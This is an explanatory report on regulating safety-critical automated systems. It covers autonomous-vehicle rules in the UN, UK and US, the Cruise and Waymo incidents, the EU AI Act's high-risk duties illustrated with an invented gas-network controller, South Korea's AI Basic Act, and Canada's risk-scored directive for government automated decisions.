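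Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main parts of the January draft. The manufacturer must run a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, with periodic independent audits inside and outside the company. It must test the vehicle on tracks, on real roads and in simulation, and show that the simulations are credible. The authority evaluates this evidence and may ask for demonstrations or more tests. The safety case combines the results and must show that the residual risk is not unreasonable. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and revise its list of hazards based on what it finds. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder.

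The regulation sets few hard thresholds. For example, it requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but gives no permitted rate. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the text relies more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The regulation is therefore largely a management-based rule, with the weakness that Coglianese and Lazer found in food safety plans. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, the approval authority can do this evaluation, but it needs engineers who can find what the manufacturer missed.

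### The miles calculation

A regulator could instead set a maximum death rate and ask the company to prove it by driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far the cars would have to go. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that wants to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher needs

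3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars are no deadlier than the average driver. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The company would have changed its software many times by then.

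Less severe crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the same kind of proof, and the fleet could drive them in two months. But injuries predict deaths only if the two occur in the same proportion as they do with human drivers. A car might avoid almost every minor collision but, once in 50 million miles, fail to recognise a person lying in the road and kill them. It would have an excellent injury record but kill people at nearly twice the human rate.

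Simulation can supply rare situations. A developer can take one near miss, vary the speeds and distances thousands of times, and run the whole set on every new software version. The results depend on how realistically the simulated sensors, brakes and people behave, and they will not include a hazard that nobody thought to simulate. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, notes that no single validation method is enough under the UN rules.

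### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Its researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, reported in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 on 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crash rates with human rates in the same cities:

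| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 87% to 99% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% rarer, and crashes that injured cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% rarer. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had very few such crashes. The study covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, so it is too small to show whether deaths were also rarer. A fleet with the average American death rate would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death.

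Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites a separate study that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo supplied data for that study too.

Critics mostly question the human baseline. Waymo must report almost every crash, however minor, while people often settle minor crashes without calling the police, so researchers raise the human figure by an estimate of the unreported crashes. That correction probably doesn't explain the result. If a third of human injury crashes went unreported, a 92% reduction with the correction would still be 88% without it. It is harder to correct for the age of Waymo's cars, which are newer than average, and for the company's choice of where and in what weather they drive.

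The average driver may also be too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, and British law sets its standard by such drivers.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally" in specified places and circumstances. A vehicle drives legally if its risk of breaking traffic rules is acceptably low, and safely if it meets an acceptable standard, which the transport secretary must set out in a statement of safety principles. In setting these principles, the transport secretary must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

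The government published a draft statement in June 2026 that set the standard at the level of such a driver and no higher. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found this unambitious for a machine. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or knew how to measure one. The draft has ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. If a company uses data on human drivers to support its case, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and the locations should be comparable. The Waymo study's comparison with average drivers would not meet these conditions.

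*Automated vehicles* also explains why the draft has no numerical target. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the next few years, and collision figures come too late to help a minister decide on authorisation. The government instead wants to test for the behaviours of a good driver, as a driving examiner does. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, modelled on a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. This kind of test is practical, but an hour of good driving gives little evidence about an event that occurs once in 50 million miles.

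The Act requires a company to take responsibility for each authorised vehicle and ensure that it continues to pass the test. The minister can demand information, and can suspend an authorisation if the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction or while investigating a suspected one. The Act also makes it a crime for a regulated company to withhold certain safety information. These protections do not yet apply, because the minister cannot authorise vehicles under the Act until the statement takes effect. The government aims to have the secondary legislation ready by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

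### Self-certification and crash reports in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal official approves the vehicles before sale. NHTSA learns about problems largely through its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes on public roads. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since 16 June 2025. It covers crashes in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice:

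| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 calendar days | No report |
| Property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
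| Less damage, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the following month | No report |

A news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. Failing to report fully and truthfully can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reporting duty lasts three years from April 2025, when the order was issued.

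NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. The last item would help readers tell whether the safety case failed or the car was driving somewhere it shouldn't have been. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report the miles driven with the system engaged, so that people can calculate crash rates.

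If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, federal law requires it to notify NHTSA and fix the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can investigate, demand documents and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. As with medical devices, a recall may involve only a software update. The agency may move closer to the UN approach. In October 2026 it gave the UN's drafting group a list of potential guidance chapters, including one on safety cases (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

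### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to pull out of traffic, and the car dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

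Pulling over is a safety mechanism and the right response to most minor collisions. Here it made the injuries worse because the system did not recognize that a person was under the car.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met regulators that day and played a video of the crash, but did not mention what happened after the first stop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to that stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted playback. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

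California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Even at one such crash per 10 million miles, the chance of driving that far without one is 61%, so Cruise's earlier record could not have ruled out the fault.

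A year later, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to accept at least two years of closer reporting. It then paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension probably mattered more to Cruise than these penalties, because its business was driverless rides. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

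### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those passes occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to solve the problem.

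The vehicles hit no one during these passes, so none of the passes counted as a "crash" under the Standing General Order, which defines a crash as involving physical contact. NHTSA had to rely on a video and on footage from a school district's cameras. The order does not stop the agency from investigating incidents without a crash, and in early December it sent Waymo detailed questions that the company was legally required to answer. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that month.

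The cars had already received the new software by then. The recall put the defect and Waymo's proposed remedy on the public record but did not require an independent test of the remedy. Austin reported more illegal passes afterwards. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry.

In Britain, a single traffic infraction by an authorised vehicle would be grounds for suspension. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to look for safety-relevant occurrences, which should reveal some failures that American crash reports miss. But a car that does not recognise a school bus's stop arm may not record the violation, so the manufacturer may still need footage from a camera on the bus to find out.

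## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies across industries, unlike the rules for medical devices and automated cars, which each cover one. It sets the same duties for all AI systems that it classes as high-risk because they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act also bans a few practices outright, has separate rules for general-purpose models and imposes few or no requirements on most other AI systems. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties, so no company has to comply with them before December 2027.

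Suppose a gas company (the deployer) uses a system sold by a software company (the provider) to control the pressure in a city's gas network. Every minute the system reads pressure sensors across the city and adjusts the valves at 40 regulator stations. Too much pressure can start fires in homes, while too little puts out pilot lights, and unburned gas may then leak into kitchens when the pressure returns.

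The system and its figures are invented, but a similar accident happened in Massachusetts in September 2018, when conventional pressure regulators, without any AI, overfilled a gas network. Workers had disconnected an old main, but the regulators' pressure-sensing lines were still connected to it. As the pressure in the old main fell, the regulators let more and more gas into the pipes still in use. The fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings.

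### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that the system must be a product under one of the EU safety laws that the Act lists, or a safety component of such a product, and that the product must need a third-party conformity assessment under that law. MRI scanners meet both conditions. Software that cuts off the gas in a household boiler when the flame goes out would probably meet them too.

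The other route to high-risk classification is a list of uses in the Act's Annex III. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives its eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area the Act names particular uses, such as filtering job applications or scoring people's creditworthiness. For infrastructure, these include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, because, according to the European Commission, a failure there could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy. The gas company's pressure controller qualifies as high-risk by this route.

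A provider can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. One that ranks the applicants would not, and a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

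The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to any authority that asks. Deciding that a system is exempt saves the company a great deal of work, and authorities may never ask for its reasons. The pressure controller is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption, though. The Commission says a fire alarm controller in a data centre, for example, cannot use any of the four exceptions because of its role in prevention.

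### How the amendment narrowed "safety component"

Both routes depend on the term "safety component". The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed that term (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, automation, performance or quality control, with no bearing on safety, do not count. Lawmakers explained that the old definition was unclear and risked covering systems that posed little danger.

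A system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes two ways to qualify, by purpose or by the consequences of failure. The provider of the gas software therefore can't avoid the rules just by marketing it as a way to save energy. The text seems to leave a small gap for efficiency software whose failure would damage only property, because the exception that brings such software back in mentions only health and safety.

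Cases involving backups are harder. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, software that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance is not high-risk if separate safety systems keep working when it fails. The provider of a pressure controller could make the same argument about its mechanical shut-off valves. An authority would then have to ask whether the valves are separate from the controller. In Massachusetts, the backup regulators took their readings from the same disused pipe as the main ones, so they failed together. In the pressure-controller example, the authority would not need to ask this, because the provider sells its software to keep the pressure within safe limits, which makes it a safety component by purpose.

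The guidelines give companies some help with such cases. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

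### Article 9, step by step

Article 9, the central high-risk rule, requires the provider to run a risk management system. The gas software's provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the gas company uses the system as intended. For example, a broken sensor might report low pressure, or demand on a cold morning might exceed any in the training data.

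The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. For example, an operator might silence an alarm that goes off too often, or the gas company might connect another supplier's demand forecaster that occasionally sends nonsensical forecasts. But the provider only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or information, so the gas company remains responsible for corroded pipes.

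Next, the provider estimates the risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose sensor faults occur 20 times a year in a city, and the software responds to 1 in 1,000 of them by raising the pressure to a dangerous level. That makes one dangerous event every 50 years. If the provider sells the software to 20 similar cities, it should expect one every two and a half years.

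The provider then adopts measures in the order used in product law. For example, it could first limit by design how far the software can open a valve, then add an independent sensor that triggers a shut-off, and finally train the operators. After that, it must judge the residual risk acceptable. As with medical devices, the law sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

Before sale, the provider tests the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, which prevents the provider from choosing them to fit the results. If the threshold is a dangerous response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 sensor faults, then by the rule of three, the provider needs to simulate about 3,000 independent faults without a dangerous response.

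The risk management process continues for the whole life of the system. The provider must use data from the system's use to update its risk estimates, and must regularly review and update its work.

Nearly all of Article 9 concerns how the provider works rather than what the system must be like. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 87 separate duties. They classed all 18 duties in Article 9 as setting up or running a process. Of the 87 duties, 27 (31%) directly addressed a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data or people trusting a machine too much. The 31% is a rough figure, because the four people who classified the duties were all AI engineers or researchers at the same institution and agreed least often about that category. Article 9's focus on process is still clear,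 and it makes the article a management-based rule.

### What level of accuracy is appropriate?

Article 15 requires the system itself to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity, throughout its life. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the Act sets neither a metric nor a threshold. Their example is an app that detects skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always reported "no melanoma" would be right almost every time.

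The same is true of gas. A year has 525,600 minutes. If the pressure is heading for danger in 50 of them, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. The provider therefore needs to measure missed dangers and false alarms separately, and then decide how to weigh them against each other. Suppose one version of the software misses 1 dangerous fault in a test and cuts off the gas needlessly 40 times, while another misses 3 and cuts it off needlessly 5 times. If a missed fault is U times as bad as a needless cut-off, the two versions score U + 40 and 3U + 5, and the lower score is better. The scores are equal at U = 17.5, so a provider that sets U higher than this will choose the first version, and one that sets it lower will choose the second.

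No test can show what U should be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people would reject any such factor, because using one means treating a death as worth a certain amount of inconvenience. The provider also has to choose the test data and the threshold for release. If the data come from three mild winters, the score is a poor guide to how the system will perform in a severe one. If the threshold is based on how well human controllers perform, the provider has to choose between the average controller and the best.

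The provider must document its metrics and explain why they suit the system, so an inspector can at least see the choices. These are easier to see if the provider reports missed faults and needless cut-offs separately, because a combined score can hide the value of U that someone built into it.

### People, logs and the gas company's part

The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Operators must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware that people tend to trust machines too readily. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the legal requirements into practical checks. For example, an assessor would confirm that an operator can take manual control at any time and that the system hands over to a person when it fails.

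Both checks are harder to pass than they look. With 40 stations and an adjustment every minute, the pressure controller makes 57,600 adjustments a day, and nobody can review them the way a pharmacist reviews doses. The operators rely on alarms, so the quality of their oversight depends on the alarm settings. Stopping the system also has to be safe. If the stop button froze every valve in position, the pressure would climb as soon as people turned off their heating. A better design returns control of the valves to mechanical regulators with fixed settings.

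The system must log events automatically, and each company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The gas company must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and monitor its performance. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effects on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system, but the Act exempts infrastructure systems from that assessment.

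Within the high-risk class, the same articles apply whether a system could injure one person or destroy a street. The duties grow with the possible harm mainly through the provider's judgement, because the provider must match oversight to the risk and ensure that the residual risk is acceptable. The amendment also adjusts some duties to company size. Small and medium-sized providers, and somewhat larger ones (small mid-caps), may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, regardless of how dangerous the product is.

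### Who checks the work?

Before it sells the software, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For most listed uses, including infrastructure such as gas supply, the provider does this itself by checking its documents, quality management and design against the Act and signing a declaration. Among the listed uses, outside bodies assess only certain biometric systems. AI in products such as gas boilers follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves an outside body. The manufacturer can still assess its own product if that law offers the option and the manufacturer applies the official standards.

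Self-assessment is especially difficult for a provider that builds on someone else's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a hiring system that used another company's general-purpose model to read CVs and score applicants. The provider of the hiring system is responsible for complying with the Act, but the model's developer holds much of the technical information needed to prove compliance. The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to provide the necessary information and access, and the 2026 amendment lets authorities fine suppliers that break this rule. Fines may make suppliers more cooperative, but they won't help if the suppliers cannot explain the model's behaviour either.

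### When is an updated system a new one?

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If the provider of the gas software planned a yearly retraining on new weather data and documented its limits, the retraining does not count as a substantial modification. If the provider extends the software to high-pressure pipelines between cities, it needs a new assessment.

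*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case in which it's hard to tell whether an AI system is still the same system after it has been changed. A hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients are urgent. After a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays the same, and the provider insists that the system does too, but many of the doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

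Ferrario proposes writing down what the system does, which standards it must meet and how well it meets them. If any of these changes, the system counts as a new one, unless the provider arranged for the change in advance. This would make disputes easier to settle, because both sides could look at the same document. Read strictly, though, the proposal would also count a system as new when its accuracy improves, so a company might put off improvements to avoid the paperwork. The Act's own test is looser on this point, since a better system may comply just as well as the old one.

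A deployer can become a provider by substantially changing a system. If the gas company's engineers retrain the software and the change is substantial, the company takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then give it technical documentation, access for testing and information about known failures, unless the original provider had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

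### Monitoring and incident deadlines

The provider must carry out post-market monitoring under a written plan. The Commission was supposed to impose a template for these plans, but under the amendment it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

For the gas network, the duties to act again look like this:

| Event | Software company (provider) | Gas company (deployer) |
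|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Analyse performance data and update the risk assessment | Watch the system and follow the instructions |
| Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | New conformity assessment | The same, if the gas company made the change |
| Sign that the system is dangerous | Investigate, correct or withdraw it, and tell the authority | Stop using it, and tell the provider and the authority |
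| Serious incident | Report to the authority | Tell the provider at once, then the authority |

A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report the incident as soon as it has established that the system probably played a part. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

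If an overpressure kills someone but the gas supply recovers, the provider has 10 days to report it, or 2 days if it also damages part of the network beyond repair. If a backup valve stops the overpressure in time, the provider has nothing to report, because no harm followed. Only the monitoring plan can capture such near misses, and a provider that wants to learn from them has to arrange for the gas company to share them.

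### The new timetable

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The new dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including the gas software (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

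The amendment removes most of the Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement of the Act. Schnitzer and colleagues reported that the European standards bodies had not finished the full set by May 2026. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that supervise the rules. The lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would raise costs sharply and risk the rules failing in practice. A small company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, pay for the tests and perhaps start again when the standard came out.

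The main argument against the delay is that the standards may not provide what companies are waiting for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to set out a procedure for choosing metrics and leave the difficult choices to providers. Standards are also voluntary, and EU product laws are supposed to be precise enough to follow without them. People wronged by a hiring or credit system have to wait 16 months longer for these protections.

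The delay also exempts more systems from the high-risk duties, because the Act does not apply them to a system already on the market at the starting date until its design changes significantly. The lawmakers explain that having one copy on the market by then is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. If the provider sells its gas software to a single city by 1 December 2027, it can go on selling the same model to private gas companies for years without complying. The exemption won't last long for software that changes often, but it could last a long time for industrial software that companies are reluctant to change. It also gives the provider a reason to put off a redesign that would make the system safer.

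A short delay was easy to justify when neither the standards nor the supervisors were in place. The generous treatment of older systems is harder to defend, because late standards are no reason to keep a system exempt once the standards arrive.

### Fines

A company that breaches the high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the amendment extends this to small mid-caps. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, while a small software company selling the same pressure controller, with a turnover of €10 million, could be fined no more than €300,000. Fines that a company can survive make sense for late paperwork, but €300,000 is a weak deterrent against breaches that could lead to an explosion costing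 hundreds of times as much. For a small company, the authority's power to take the product off the market is probably the greater threat.

### No fixed interval

Critics can object that the Act does not specify how often a provider must reassess risks. Article 9 requires "regular" review, which a company could interpret as every five years.

The objection is right about the gas software but not about every high-risk system. Where an outside body certifies a system, the certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for products, and the body must reassess the system before renewing the certificate. A provider that assesses itself has no certificate to renew, so the Act sets no fixed interval for reassessing its system.

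The trigger for substantial modifications does not fill the gap, because it does not cover performance drift. Suppose the gas company starts mixing hydrogen into its gas, and thousands of households replace their boilers with heat pumps. The flow through the pipes no longer resembles the training data, though nobody has changed the software. Schnitzer and colleagues found that none of the 27 AI-specific duties explicitly covers this kind of shift. A good monitoring plan would detect it, and Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection among their checks, but the provider writes the plan. Requiring a fresh assessment of self-assessed systems at least every four years would add little work for careful providers, since they would already have most of the evidence.

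### Can risks to rights be put into numbers?

The method in Article 9 depends on estimating the probability and severity of harm. This is possible for gas explosions, but it is much less clear that it can be done for a loss of privacy or an unfair rejection by a hiring system. Some legal scholars consider it a contradiction to measure the value of a right at all. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment of the proposed Act that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights.

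*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the two can be reconciled. Courts already rank interferences with rights when they decide that one person's privacy outweighs another's business interest, and they sometimes assign an interference a monetary value. An EU court awarded one man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data outside the EU. A provider can likewise rank harms as low, medium or high without assigning each a monetary value.

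Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act considers the severity of a harm before its probability, rather than multiplying the two. It bans some practices however unlikely the harm, and it lists uses as high-risk because the harm would be severe. Probability matters only afterwards, for example when a provider claims the exemption for systems without significant risk. Multiplying would treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 100 people as equal to a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills one, because both come to 0.01 deaths a year. On their reading, the provider should give more attention to the explosion.

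More worryingly, Gasiola and colleagues argue that numbers are easy to manipulate even where they are appropriate, a problem they call "risk hacking". The gas software responds dangerously to 0.1% of sensor faults. The chance of at least one such response in a year is about 2% in one city and 33% across all 20. All three figures are correct, so a provider that wants a low number can report the 0.1%. It could also collect very little data, see no failures and report a probability of zero, which the rule of three would not support. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make such manipulation visible.

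The objection about rights therefore does not invalidate the method. A provider of hiring software can measure how often it rejects qualified women and qualified men, but how large a difference is tolerable is a judgement that no measurement can settle. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found the same kind of judgement in a cancer test, even though the harm there is physical and the data are good. The weakness in both cases is that the company with the most to gain from a lenient judgement makes it first, and for most listed uses nobody else has to review it before the system goes on sale.

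### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also regulates AI through a list of "high-impact" uses, including energy supply, drinking water, health care, hiring and loan decisions. A company must check whether its system is on the list, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must draw up a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as is technically possible, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records of these measures. The penalties are far lighter than in the EU. A company that neglects these duties can be fined only if it then disobeys a government order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

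## Government use of AI in Canada and the United States: duties set by a risk score or a category

Government agencies decide who receives a pension, a visa or a disability payment, and many now use AI for part of the work. Someone whom a benefits office wrongly refuses has nowhere else to apply. Canada and the United States have each set rules for their own agencies through instructions to officials. Canada gives every system that helps decide such cases a risk score, which places it at one of four levels with increasingly strict duties. The United States applies a single list of duties to every system it classes as "high-impact".

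### What Canada's questionnaire asks

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. The secretariat serves the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration. The directive covers systems that make, or help an official make, an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to programs that follow fixed rules as well as to machine learning, but not to systems that departments built or bought before April 2020.

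A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before it uses such a system. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Government of Canada, 2025) gives their wording. Topics of the risk questions include whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it keeps learning in use, how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible.

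Most of the mitigation questions ask whether a procedure exists, such as an audit trail that shows which version of the system made each decision, a log of the cases in which staff overrule it, or a way for people to challenge the result. The department answers the questionnaire at the start of design, when many of the questions begin "Will you", and again before launch, when they begin "Have you". A plan is therefore enough to earn points the first time, but the department publishes only the second set of results as final.

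### A benefits system near a cut-off

Suppose a department wants a system that reads applications for a disability benefit and works out who is eligible. The maximum scores below are real, but the system's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
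| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%, so the system starts in Level III.

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. With fewer points, it deducts nothing. The benefits department has 60 points, or 78%, so its score stays at 92. It then publishes its procedure for testing data for bias and begins to log overrides. Suppose these steps earn it two more points. The score becomes

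92 × 0.85 = 78.2

which is 46% of 169, and the system drops to Level II.

The first 60 mitigation points did not change the score, but the next two lowered it by almost 14. Once a department reaches 62, further safeguards do not reduce the score any more. The deduction changes a system's level only near a cut-off. Systems with raw scores from about 86 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II, while one with 110 would fall to 93.5, or 55%, and stay in Level III. A system with a raw score above about 150 stays in Level IV regardless of mitigation.

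The final score is a rough measure of residual risk, but its weights are open to question. The data questions carry more points than the impact questions. A system with the maximum points for decision and impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 60, or 36%, and land in Level II. In practice, such a system would pick up some points elsewhere, but low scores on data and design could still offset a serious effect on the applicant. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it means a department can get a lower score by knowing less about its system.

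### What changes between the levels

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials and improve testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table is based on the draft it released for comment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and the final wording may differ in places.

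| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General account on a website | Also individual reasons for every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
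| Training | Basic, by role | Basic, by role | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
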